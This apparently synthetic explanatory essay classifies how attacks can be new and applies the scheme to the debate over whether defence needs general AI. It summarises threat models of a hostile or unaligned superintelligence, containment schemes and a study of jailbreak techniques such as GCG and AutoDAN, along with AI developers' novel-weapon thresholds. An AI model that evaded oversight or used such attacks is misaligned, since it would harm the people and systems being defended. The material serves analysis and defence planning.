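# How an attack can be new: mechanism, combination, target and scale

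## The four kinds of novelty and the dispute they bear on

A novel attack is one that defenders didn't plan for. The term is used in computer security, the screening of DNA orders and the study of terrorism, and it covers at least four different things. An attacker may exploit something that nobody knew was exploitable, combine familiar steps in an unexpected way, strike something that nobody thought to protect, or do something familiar at a volume or speed that overwhelms the usual response. The differences between these matter a great deal to a dispute in AI policy. Some people hold that defenders will need general artificial intelligence, because capable attackers (criminals with AI systems, or the AI systems themselves) will invent attacks that specialised defences cannot handle. Others think specialised defences will be enough, provided that people build them early enough and make the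 things they protect sturdier.

### An office building with badge doors

In an ordinary office building, staff open the doors with badges, a guard sits in the lobby, and a security firm sends a van when something looks wrong. The manager has listed the ways an outsider might cause trouble, with a response to each: copied badges, tailgating (walking in close behind somebody who has just used a badge) and false fire alarms. If the log shows one badge in two places, the firm cancels the badge and sends a van. The guard stops anyone who comes in on someone else's badge. A fire alarm unlocks the exits so people can leave, and a marshal stands at each exit to keep outsiders out.

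The manager's list is a *catalogue*, a list of the attack types that a defender has written down and planned for. Whether an attack is new depends on which catalogue it is compared with and how detailed the entries are. The *mechanism* of a step in an attack is the property of the attacked system that makes the step work. For example, a copied badge works because the badge reader checks only the card's number.

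Now suppose that the readers restart with the lock released after a short power cut, and that neither the manufacturer nor the manager knows about this fault. An intruder who uses it relies on a property that no entry describes, which makes this a *novel mechanism*. If the fault is in the reader's software, it is also a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. But a zero-day is not always a novel mechanism, because the flaw is usually of an old type. If the manager's list already had an entry for "readers that fail open", the manager could fairly say that only the instance was new.

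A different intruder sets off the fire alarm, waits in the car park with the staff, and walks back in among two hundred people when the all-clear comes. The alarm alone would fail because of the marshals, and tailgating alone would fail because of the guard. But the marshals leave at the all-clear, and no guard can check two hundred faces against their badges in five minutes. A *novel combination* like this one joins known mechanisms to achieve something that none achieves alone and that the defences against each did not take into account.

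An attack has a *novel target* when it uses a known method against an asset, victim or system that the defender had not listed as attackable. For example, suppose the panel that runs the ventilation accepts the same badges as the doors, and somebody with a copied badge turns off the air on a hot afternoon. The manager's list includes copied badges but not the panel, because the manager was thinking about rooms.

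Finally, copied badges open doors at a thousand buildings in one night. Every log records what it should and the instructions cover every case, but the security firm has only six vans to send. The method and the targets are familiar, but the attack has *novel scale*, meaning that its volume, speed or simultaneity exceeds what the firm sized its defence for.

One attack can show several kinds of novelty. The reader fault, used at a thousand buildings, is new in both mechanism and scale. A single label would record only one of these, so it is better to use a *novelty profile*, which lists which of the four kinds an attack shows and at what level of detail.

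### Defences, narrow and general

*Catalogue matching* detects attacks by their similarity to recorded ones. The guard has a folder of photographs of people the firm has caught before. Virus scanners look for signatures, which are stretches of code characteristic of known malware. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) describes the biological counterpart, in which a model inside a DNA-synthesis line compares every requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments.

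*Anomaly detection* uses a learned model of normal behaviour to flag departures from it. If a cleaner's badge has opened the side door at six every morning for a year, a program trained on the logs can raise an alarm when the badge opens the door at three. Nouri notes that banks already use such models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and he proposes training others on the normal readings of a power grid.

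A *category-independent constraint* limits what any attack can do, without the defender having to recognise the attack. For example, a safe with its own key stays shut to every badge, copied or genuine. Examples in computing include memory-safe code (written in languages that rule out a large class of programming errors), isolating one system from another, and rate limits. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives secure backups, manual modes of operation, paper ballots, and the decision to keep the nuclear arsenal off the open internet as examples on a national scale. Defenders still have to work out in advance which risks to rule out. The same paper suggests that AI could help by brainstorming hypothetical risks, and could help more as it becomes more inventive.

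A *narrow defensive tool* is a system that somebody built for one defensive job in one domain, such as a malware scanner or a DNA-order screener. What counts as general is harder to pin down. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, describe a ladder in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*: each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task, so that generality comes in degrees. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set a threshold instead. They plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence.)

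The dispute is about a slightly more specific ability, *cross-domain general intelligence*, which means applying knowledge from one field to a problem in another without having been built for that pairing. A consultant who has never guarded a building uses it when they work out, from knowing how fire drills go, what the lobby will look like at the all-clear. A system can have this ability without having ambitions of its own. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an encyclopedia entry on the LessWrong forum, distinguishes a service, which delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, from an agent, which pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

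### The argument that defence needs general AI

Put as explicitly as possible, the argument runs as follows.

1. Attack surfaces are broad. An attacker can choose among software, biology, infrastructure and the people who run them.
2. A sufficiently capable attacker will find pathways outside the known categories of attack.
3. Narrow defensive tools cover only known categories.
4. Therefore narrow defensive tools are not enough.
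5. Only a defender with general intelligence can cover what narrow tools leave open.
6. Therefore defence needs general AI.

Premise 1 matters because the defender has to hold every domain in which a defeat would be disastrous, while the attacker has to win in only one. Premise 5 is easy to leave out because 4 seems to lead directly to 6, but someone who accepts 4 could instead conclude that governments should keep the capability away from attackers, that engineers should build things that survive attacks of any sort, or that no adequate defence exists. The people who come closest to holding the argument differ mostly over this step.

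Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the strongest claims for premise 2 in *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes that a powerful AI searches parts of the space of options that people do not, so people cannot foresee all of its options. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study the design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical regularities they have never heard of. He thinks people understand human minds about as poorly, and that someone who fights a superintelligence in that domain should expect to lose to a strategy they could not understand even if they saw all of it.

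Yudkowsky also holds something like premise 5, for one particular task. He denies that there is any "pivotal weak use" of AI, meaning a way to use a system too weak to be dangerous to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. That task is much harder than catching an intruder or a computer virus. The attacker he has in mind is also a machine much smarter than any human, so his claim may not apply to a criminal with a good chatbot. And he does not recommend the conclusion, because he thinks a system strong enough for the pivotal task would itself be lethal unless its makers had aligned it (given it goals that leave people alive), which he thinks they are not on course to do. He also doubts that a system's abilities stay limited to the job people train it for, since any method that learns to drive red cars can drive blue ones. If he is right, a defensive tool that is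 good enough may not remain narrow.

Shah and colleagues give a milder version. Supervising a system becomes harder as its abilities exceed the supervisor's, especially at machine speed, so for sufficiently powerful systems they would use AI as well as human overseers. They also want AI to harden society's defences, for instance by patching infrastructure quickly. But they leave novel risks from superintelligence to future work, so they do not try to plan for premise 2 as Yudkowsky states it.

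Other writers accept much of premises 1 to 4 but reach different conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan report in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that the journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI is abnormal among technologies because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers. He concludes that governments may have to restrict what companies release. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up, because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to weaponise than to defend against. They want states to build the means to halt AI development. Even a reader who grants premise 5 might hesitate to call general AI sufficient, since a defending system would have to stay within the law and a hostile one would not.

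### The case for building defences on purpose

Nouri puts the opposing view most directly. He argues that companies spend most of their money on making general-purpose models more capable, and that specialised systems can defend the grid and screen DNA orders but an off-the-shelf chatbot will not. He proposes models with a single mission, trained on normal activity as well as on attack patterns. By including normal activity, he in effect denies premise 3, because a model that has learned what normal looks like can flag a departure that matches no recorded attack. His evidence varies in strength. Fraud detection and email filtering are in daily use, and a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed that AI systems could find and patch software flaws automatically, but the defences for power grids and DNA synthesis are proposals he wants funded. He does not expect a final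 victory, and likens attackers to pathogens that evolve around vaccines.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, only partly supports the case for narrow tools, though he is sometimes taken for an ally of it. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, consists of many bounded services, including the service of developing new ones. In a talk on the model, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" has the same role in its name as "general" has in AGI. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a follow-up written after large language models arrived, also treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Drexler therefore accepts that defenders will want general capability but denies that it has to reside in one agent, and so also denies that a collection of bounded tools must have the same blind spots as each tool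 in it.

Drexler's account of how such a collection could contain a hostile superintelligence depends on preparing first. AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulations, with physical assumptions that favour the attackers and a large resource advantage for the defenders. People would then deploy the security services that had won by a wide margin. Surveillance would establish upper limits on the physical capabilities of anyone untrustworthy, and the services would respond to cautious generalisations of the worst attacks found in the exercises, so nobody would have to predict the particular attack. Drexler adds that some operating systems already have mathematically provable security guarantees. But he calls the scheme an abstract sketch, and its security services would operate at a superintelligent level, far beyond that of a virus scanner.

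In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed what he calls defensive acceleration. Barnett and Scher summarise it as heavy investment in defence-oriented technologies to counter offensive uses. They direct their objection about biological weapons at this proposal, and it would count equally against Nouri.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the effects of AI are unforeseeable, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they speak of the "false comfort of prediction". But they deny that defence depends on foresight. They propose resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. The internet brought worms, programs that spread by themselves through networks and did billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded with rewards for reporting flaws, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and faster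 patching. Narrow tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program masses of malformed input, have for years found vulnerabilities at a scale no human can match. They concede in their later essay that the transition was rough. For a while teenagers could take down leading shopping sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

Anyone who wants to use AI for defence, whether narrow or general, faces the problem that attackers can also use a tool that finds software flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore treats the net effect of defensive AI on the balance between attack and defence as hard to predict.

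### Four readings of "outside the known categories"

Premises 2 and 3 both refer to known categories, and step 4 follows only if the term means the same thing in each. Someone might support premise 2 by pointing to ingenious combinations, and premise 3 by pointing out that a scanner has no signature for an undiscovered flaw. Both observations may be correct, but they don't establish step 4 for either combinations or undiscovered flaws, because each kind of novelty has support for only one of the two premises.

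If the words refer to new mechanisms, premise 2 means that attackers will discover things about readers, cells or minds that defenders do not know. Yudkowsky's air conditioner is an example of this kind. Shah and colleagues also remark that AI systems may grasp domains which people do not natively understand, though their example, AlphaFold, is a protein-structure system built for one job. Whether premise 3 holds then depends on the family of defence. The guard's folder of photographs cannot contain the reader fault, but a log monitor might flag a door that opened without a badge, and the safe stays locked in any case.

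The fire-alarm intruder discovers nothing, so for combinations, premise 2 concerns the ability to put known things together. Premise 3 becomes awkward to state, because the building's defences cover both entries but not the two occurring in sequence. It is an open question whether covering the sequence takes general intelligence or only a tool that receives both signals.

In the ventilation panel case, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 1, because the surface was broad and the manager left the panel off the list. The check for copied badges would work on the panel if somebody connected the panel to the log, so premise 3 is true of the place but not of the method. A hospital with poor security is a different case, because its defenders know it is a target but have not equipped it.

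The thousand break-ins satisfy premise 2 only loosely, because they require organisation but very little invention. Premise 3 could be true without explaining the failure, because the category is known and the tools recognise every copied badge. Shah and colleagues suggest that ordinary human abilities, run at much larger scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. If so, enough volume might become something new in kind. But the security firm has more ordinary options, such as hiring more vans or setting the readers to lock out a badge after a few uses in a night, and a defender of premise 5 would have to show why neither is enough.

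## Deciding what an attack is new relative to

An attack is new only relative to a particular catalogue of known attacks, so whoever classifies it should first name the catalogue, its date, its owner and how detailed its entries are. The intruder's use of the faulty badge readers was new relative to the building manager's list on the morning of the break-in, but it may not be new relative to the manager's revised list that evening, or to a locksmith's list.

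### Public catalogues of flaws and attacks

The levels are easiest to see in computer security, because MITRE, an American nonprofit, publishes catalogues at several of them. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products and gives each a number. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake that lead to such flaws. Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) lists common approaches attackers use to exploit weaknesses.

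MITRE's *CAPEC Glossary* defines three levels of attack pattern. A meta pattern is an abstract method, often not tied to a particular technology. A standard pattern is a specific technique, often one part of a complete attack. A detailed pattern follows an attack on a particular technology from start to finish, and often chains several standard patterns together. A defender who plans from the detailed patterns has therefore already considered some combinations, while one who plans only from the standard patterns may have a defense against each step but none against the steps used in sequence.

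The fourth catalogue, ATT&CK, records what real attackers have done in their campaigns, whereas CAPEC's patterns are abstract, as Radical Notion's *MITRE ATT&CK vs CAPEC* explains. A technique that researchers have described but no attacker has yet used can therefore be new relative to ATT&CK but old relative to CAPEC.

Suppose the office building has a visitor-registration page on the internet. The program behind it pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types the right text can make the database run commands of their own. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language programs use to work with databases. Nobody has noticed the flaw in this particular product. Radical Notion's *What is CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification)?* uses SQL injection to show how the catalogues are linked. An attack pattern targets a type of weakness,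 and that weakness appears as a concrete flaw in some product.

| Catalogue | What one entry covers | Is the flaw in the registration page new? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | One flaw in one product | Yes, until somebody reports it |
| CWE | A type of mistake | No, it is CWE-89 |
| CAPEC | A general way of exploiting a type of mistake | No, it is CAPEC-66 |
| ATT&CK | Something real attackers do | No, there is an entry for breaking in through internet-facing programs |

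The intruders used an unknown flaw, but programmers have known for decades how to prevent flaws of that kind. Which of these facts matters depends on the defence being assessed. A scanner that looks for products with listed flaws works at the CVE level and would miss this one. A tool that checks whether a program keeps typed text separate from its commands works at the CWE level, and could catch the flaw before anyone listed it.

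### The attack as a record

Writing an attack as a record with four fields, A = (M, J, T, V), makes it easier to compare with a catalogue. M is the set of mechanisms that the steps rely on. J is the order of the steps and what each one supplies to the next. T is the target, and V is the volume and speed, including how much happens at once. M and T correspond to the mechanisms and targets that the owner has listed, J to the sequences that the owner's defences take into account, and V to the load that the owner sized those defences for. Each kind of novelty is a difference between the attack and the catalogue in one field.

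- The mechanism is new if at least one member of M matches no entry at the stated level of detail.
- The combination is new if every member of M is listed but J, which has to achieve more than any step does alone, is not among the sequences that the defences take into account.
- The target is new if the method is known and T is missing from the list of things the owner regards as attackable.
- The scale is new if the method and targets are known and V exceeds the load that the owner sized the defence for.

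The last two definitions require a known method, yet the reader fault used at a thousand buildings seems to be new in both mechanism and scale. Varying one field at a time resolves this. If copied badges replaced the reader fault and everything else stayed the same, a thousand simultaneous break-ins would still overwhelm six vans. The scale is therefore new in its own right and belongs in the novelty profile next to the mechanism.

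The fire-alarm intruder's record is shorter. M contains two facts about the building, that an alarm empties it through unlocked exits and that people can walk in behind others. J is the timing of the re-entry, after the all-clear. T is the offices, and V is one person, once. Only J is missing from the manager's list, so the profile's only entry is a new combination at the level of the building's own procedures.

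### Novelty relative to an observer

Researchers in machine learning have a similar problem with systems that leave the laboratory and meet things absent from their training. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty as sufficient dissimilarity from everything in a recorded history. If E is the set of states that the system has encountered, a state w′ is new when

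min D(w, w′) > δ, where the minimum runs over every w in E.

D measures how different two states are for the task, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as none. Each choice of history, measure and threshold gives a different theory of novelty, so any task has infinitely many. The four-field record is in effect one such choice, with a separate measure for each field and the level of detail serving as δ. Separate fields matter because a single number would show that an attack was unfamiliar but not in what respect.

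The framework also separates three places where novelty can occur. World novelty is a difference in the world, observation novelty is a difference that appears in the system's sensor data, and agent novelty is an input that the system cannot match to any known state, or that it flags as new. Novelty can occur in one of these places without occurring in the others. The fire-alarm intruder is close to what Boult and colleagues call an imperceptible novelty, because the log shows an alarm, an all-clear and a crowd coming back, just as it would after a drill. If the manager replaces a camera and the lobby looks different on the screen, that is a faux novelty, since nothing in the lobby has changed.

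Something can be new without being harmful. Boult and colleagues tested their definitions on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed the physics without updating the program's assumptions. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of the push made no difference to how long the pole stayed up. A steady sideways force did make a difference, and the further it was from what the program assumed, the worse the program performed. Their framework therefore scores harm separately, as "regret", the loss beyond what the best available action would have incurred. A novelty profile likewise doesn't measure how much damage a new attack can do, which needs a separate assessment.

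In the framework, the baseline is everything the system has encountered, whether or not it remembers it, while the baseline in the method here is what somebody has written down and planned for. An attack that a previous manager saw ten years ago and never recorded is therefore familiar in the framework but new in this method. An attack that nobody has ever carried out, but that the manager imagined and prepared for, is new in the framework but familiar in this method.

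### Entries for attacks that have not happened

Defenders can therefore enlarge a catalogue by writing scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It divides possible events into ones nobody has imagined, ones somebody has imagined but which have not occurred, and ones people have observed. One group writes detailed scenarios, which moves events from the first category to the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost, and the two groups repeat the exercise. The paper models a regular institution for this work on American terrorism insurance, where the government has required insurers to estimate their losses from an invented radiological bombing in Atlanta.

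The exercise is meant to counter what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones. Even a simple insurance model, which adds up the losses from randomly timed events, needs a distribution of losses per event, and nobody can specify that without some idea of what the event is. Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, adding scenarios gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on observed history. They accept that the method cannot remove the underlying ambiguity.

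Their preference for "thick" scenarios, rich in causes and possible countermeasures, also suggests that an imagined attack should count as a catalogue entry only when it is described specifically enough to plan against. For example, a manager planning for an intruder needs to write that the marshals leave before the crowd is back inside, not just that "somebody could do something clever with the fire alarm".

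No set of scenarios will be complete. Boult and colleagues argue that a theory which generates novelties from defined states and transformations must leave some out, because everything it can generate belongs to a closed world. A defender who combines old entries by rule to produce new ones will also miss some, even after working through every combination.

### Mistakes in choosing the baseline

The easiest mistake is to judge an attack's novelty with hindsight. After the break-in, the manager adds "re-entry during an all-clear" to the list, and a consultant who reads it a month later finds nothing new about the attack. The steps also look like an obvious pair once somebody has seen them together. Using the list as it stood before the attack avoids this mistake, provided nobody adds entries that the owner "would surely have thought of".

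Whose catalogue is used matters most when somebody knows a technique and keeps it quiet. Responsible finders of software flaws do this routinely, because they tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, starting with reports it sends from January 2027. During those 30 days, a flaw is already known to Anthropic and the software's maintainers but new to every organisation that runs the software. By the definition used here, it stops being a zero-day when the maintainers receive the report, although their customers may still be exposed.

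Anthropic said in its policy statement, reported by Help Net Security, that it made the change because the old deadlines assumed two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that this assumption no longer holds as models improve. If so, an attack may be new to both its victim and its attacker and still be the third or fourth discovery of the same flaw. The record of an attack can establish only whether the catalogue's owner knew of the flaw, not how many other people did, so an attack should be described as new to the catalogue's owner.

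Broad categories cause the opposite trouble, because nothing counts as new. The meta patterns in MITRE's *CAPEC VIEW* include "Brute Force", "Flooding" and "Functionality Misuse". The fire-alarm intruder misused a function of the building, and in a sense so did whoever switched off the ventilation. Such entries are useful for designing a system, which is the purpose MITRE gives for them, but planning for "functionality misuse" would prepare a manager for very little. It is sensible to use the broadest entry for which one planned response works against every attack it covers. "Copied badges" qualifies, because cancelling the badge works for all of them. At the other extreme, someone who uses only CVE will find that nearly every newly discovered flaw counts as new, and will learn little from that.

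### One attack under many names

An attack's name is a poor guide to whether it is new. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to count the published attacks on large language models. They took 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026 and used a language model to extract every attack that somebody could carry out through a deployed model's inputs. This gave 6,366 mentions, which they reduced to 2,521 distinct attack groups by merging spelling variants, aliases and duplicates.

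The most frequently mentioned attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches automatically for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. It appeared under 29 names across 376 papers, and AutoDAN appeared under 11 names across 259 papers. Iyer and colleagues conclude that fragmented naming "inflates apparent novelty", since readers cannot tell from titles whether two papers concern the same technique. Their cross-checks found 76 conflicting or suspicious claims of novelty, and on review they corrected 33 false claims. They left 1,133 groups marked as novel. They call this figure an upper bound because their check would miss a false claim that appears in a single paper with nothing to contradict it.

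The study also shows how much a count of attacks depends on the level of detail. The 2,521 groups fall under 401 types, and those types fill 19 cells of a 24-cell grid, which sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and which layer of defence fails. Somebody could report thousands of attacks or fewer than twenty from the same literature. Merging attacks into broad types can also hide a new technique. Sixty of the types are catch-alls that each contain at least ten different techniques, and the largest, for images altered to mislead a model, contains 126.

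The exact figures should be treated with caution, partly because the same language model extracted the attacks and classified most of them. People who checked 200 of its classifications found 92% correct. A spot check showed that it had extracted 76 of 85 attacks and that those it missed were mostly less well known, which would tend to undercount new attacks. The collection also included only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey, though it covered the techniques in the other 18 through papers that cited them. These problems cast little doubt on the finding about names, which needs only a few well-documented cases to support it. Papers should therefore be compared by their records, not their titles. Two papers describe the same attack if they describe the same mechanisms, combined in the same way, against the same kind of target.

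Iyer and colleagues also added to their catalogue 106 attack types that no paper in the collection mentioned, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. They found these partly in the wider security literature and partly by reasoning about what an attacker could do. The first attack of one of these types would be new relative to the collection but not to the catalogue.

### Developers' thresholds that turn on the word "novel"

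The baseline matters to AI developers because some of their safety commitments depend on whether a model could help somebody make something new. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described CB-1 as relating to "the synthesis of non-novel weapons". *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the assessment of an earlier model, takes "known" to mean previously developed. On that reading, the catalogue lists the weapons that somebody has already made.

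CB-2 concerns novel weapons, so applying it requires the same list, this time to identify weapons that are not on it. Version 3.3 of the policy, effective May 26, 2026, revised the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold had referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. MCNAIR describes the threshold in similar terms in an outside review of the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. The revised wording thus implies that a weapon's novelty is judged against past weapons, and the model's contribution against the best living specialists.

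The word "novel" does not specify whose list of past weapons to compare an attack against, or how detailed that list should be. An altered strain of a known pathogen is new if the list records strains, but not if it records only species. An evaluator's list may also be incomplete, because states have kept weapons programmes secret. These differences matter more when a model is close to the threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

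OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more explicit about dates. To qualify for its closest tracking, a risk has to be "net new", which means that the outcome could not be achieved at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. Its example of a baseline is the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as AI tools become ordinary. "Net new" is also wider than any of the four kinds of novelty, because an old attack would qualify if frontier AI had only made it cheaper.

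The framework distinguishes High capabilities, which significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, from Critical ones, which create a qualitatively new route "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a High capability removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and the risk is largely one of novel scale. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions.

1. It can find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
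2. It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

The two conditions imply different catalogues. The first works at the level of CVE, which lists individual flaws. Every flaw the model finds could be of an old type, such as SQL injection, and only the number of flaws and the lack of human involvement would be unprecedented. The second condition needs a catalogue of strategies, such as ATT&CK or the detailed patterns in CAPEC, but the definition doesn't name one. Without it, two evaluators could watch a model carry out the same attack and disagree about whether it had reached Critical.

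OpenAI says it is concerned about novel operations because they are "unpredictable and scarce". This reason fits the second condition better than the first. A model that finds zero-days in many systems makes zero-days less scarce and, if Anthropic is right about rediscovery, more predictable.

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated both conditions and announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra met the threshold. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, so the wording may change. On September 1 the company designated Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the designation by the model's ability to find previously unknown flaws, and ways to exploit them, across many well-protected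 systems without a person guiding each step. This ability is the first condition, and a model can meet it with flaws that all belong to types in CWE, so the designation alone doesn't show that AI systems now invent attacks outside the known categories.

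## Testing for a new mechanism

An unreported flaw, like the one in the registration page, can still rely on an old mechanism. An analyst can find out whether a mechanism is new by examining each step of the attack separately.

1. State the property that the step exploits, in a sentence about the attacked system. "The reader releases the lock when it restarts" is a property. "The intruder outsmarted the reader" is not.
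2. Try to explain the step with the catalogue's entries, as they stood before the attack and at the chosen level of detail, using as many entries as it takes.
3. Look for anything left over. The mechanism is new only if the step depends on a fact about the system that no entry supplies.

The entries explain a step if somebody who knew only those entries could see why it works. In the office building, copied badges, tailgating and false alarms cannot explain why a fault in the badge reader opens a door without any badge, so the entries leave part of the attack unexplained. The order of the steps doesn't count as unexplained, because it belongs to the test for a new combination.

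Checking the response planned for an entry also helps. If that response would have failed against the step even when carried out properly, the entry is probably too broad and has hidden a leftover.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers published two attacks on processors, Spectre and Meltdown, that clearly pass this test. Both exploit the way modern processors work ahead. A program's next instruction often depends on a value in memory, which can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. The processor predicts which way the program will go and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and returns to a saved state. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that people had assumed these errors had no security implications because the processor undoes them.

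But the processor doesn't remove the data that the discarded work brought into its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A program can find out what is in the cache by timing its own reads, since cached data arrives faster. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes the victim's program to handle a secret during work that the processor will discard, so that what remains in the cache depends on the secret.

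| Step in Spectre | Property it exploits | What researchers knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cause a wrong prediction | The processor predicts from past behaviour, which other programs can influence | They had already extracted information from the prediction hardware |
| Have the victim's program handle a secret in the discarded work | The processor runs instructions that the program would never correctly reach | They knew this as a way to gain speed and assumed it was harmless |
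| Leave a trace | Discarding the work does not restore the cache | They had not recognised this as a way to get secrets out |
| Read the trace | Cached data arrives faster | They had studied cache timing attacks since about 2005 |

The only fact the known entries leave unexplained is that work a processor does by mistake and then cancels can leak a secret. A catalogue of programming errors cannot explain it, because the victim's program need not contain an error. The researchers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, warns that the safety checks recommended as good practice may make a program more susceptible. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, found both attacks independently and concluded in his slides for the Real World Crypto conference that "not all security issues are correctness issues".

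Both attacks fall under an existing entry, side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Cryptographers have studied these since the late 1990s. But the entry is too broad to settle whether the mechanism is new, because the planned response would have failed. Kocher and colleagues include the existing countermeasures to cache timing attacks among the protections whose assumptions speculative execution (working ahead on a prediction) violates.

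Meltdown doesn't need a wrong prediction. On the affected processors, when a program tries to read data belonging to the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, the processor fetches the data and even calculates with it before blocking the access. It then discards the results, but again leaves a trace in the cache. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) read protected memory this way at up to 503 kilobytes a second, without using any software flaw.

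They also found that an existing defence, KAISER, largely stopped Meltdown. Researchers had built KAISER to stop a different attack, one that reveals where the kernel keeps its data, and it doesn't block Spectre. An existing defence may therefore stop an attack that uses a new mechanism, so the success of a planned response doesn't prove that the mechanism was already known.

Part of what seemed new had already been published. Hackaday (2018) reports that Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, found a paper from the early 1990s that warned about fetching information into the cache across privilege boundaries. The mechanism was still new relative to the working assumptions of the people who designed processors and the software that ran on them, and those assumptions are what matter for judging whether the defence was prepared.

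### Several discoverers at once

Horn (2018) first reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017, and three variants were known by the time he published his account. A team in Graz wrote to Intel some months after Horn's first report, and Intel replied that the team was the fourth to report the new class of attack, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Gruber (2018). Fortune (2018) also names Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher of Cyberus Technology among the independent discoverers of Meltdown.

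Paul Kocher, who found Spectre independently of Horn, told *Wired* that the timing looked like "a crazy coincidence". Anders Fogh, who came close to finding Meltdown himself, thinks the field was ready for the discovery. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018), he compares research on processors to mapping an unknown country. Everybody starts from the same published map and so sees much the same frontier. By 2013 researchers had noticed that the processor does much of the work of reading kernel memory before it refuses an unprivileged program. By the end of 2016 they also knew that branch prediction leaked information, and several were examining the processor's pipeline, where it handles instructions in stages. That left Meltdown as a single gap surrounded by published work.

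Fogh calls this speculation, and the route is easier to see in hindsight. He pitched his idea in March 2017 to Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz, who later helped discover Meltdown, and all three were very sceptical. In July, Fogh published a negative result. The earlier papers seem to have shown people where to look without making them expect to find anything. The mechanism was still new relative to the catalogue of the time, but this history makes it harder to argue that only an extraordinary mind could have found it.

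### What attackers have used

The researchers who discovered Spectre and Meltdown had reasons to look for something new. Attackers may not share those reasons, because they only need something that works. Since mid-2014, Project Zero has kept a public record of zero-days detected in real attacks, and its yearly reviews are the best available evidence of how often attackers rely on new mechanisms.

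The reviewers compare each zero-day with earlier ones in three respects. The *bug pattern* is the type of mistake in the code, roughly a CWE entry. The *attack surface* is the component the attacker's input reaches, such as a browser's audio code or a phone's graphics driver. The *exploitation method* is how the attacker turns the mistake into useful control of the machine. The bug pattern and exploitation method are both part of the mechanism, while the attack surface is closer to the target.

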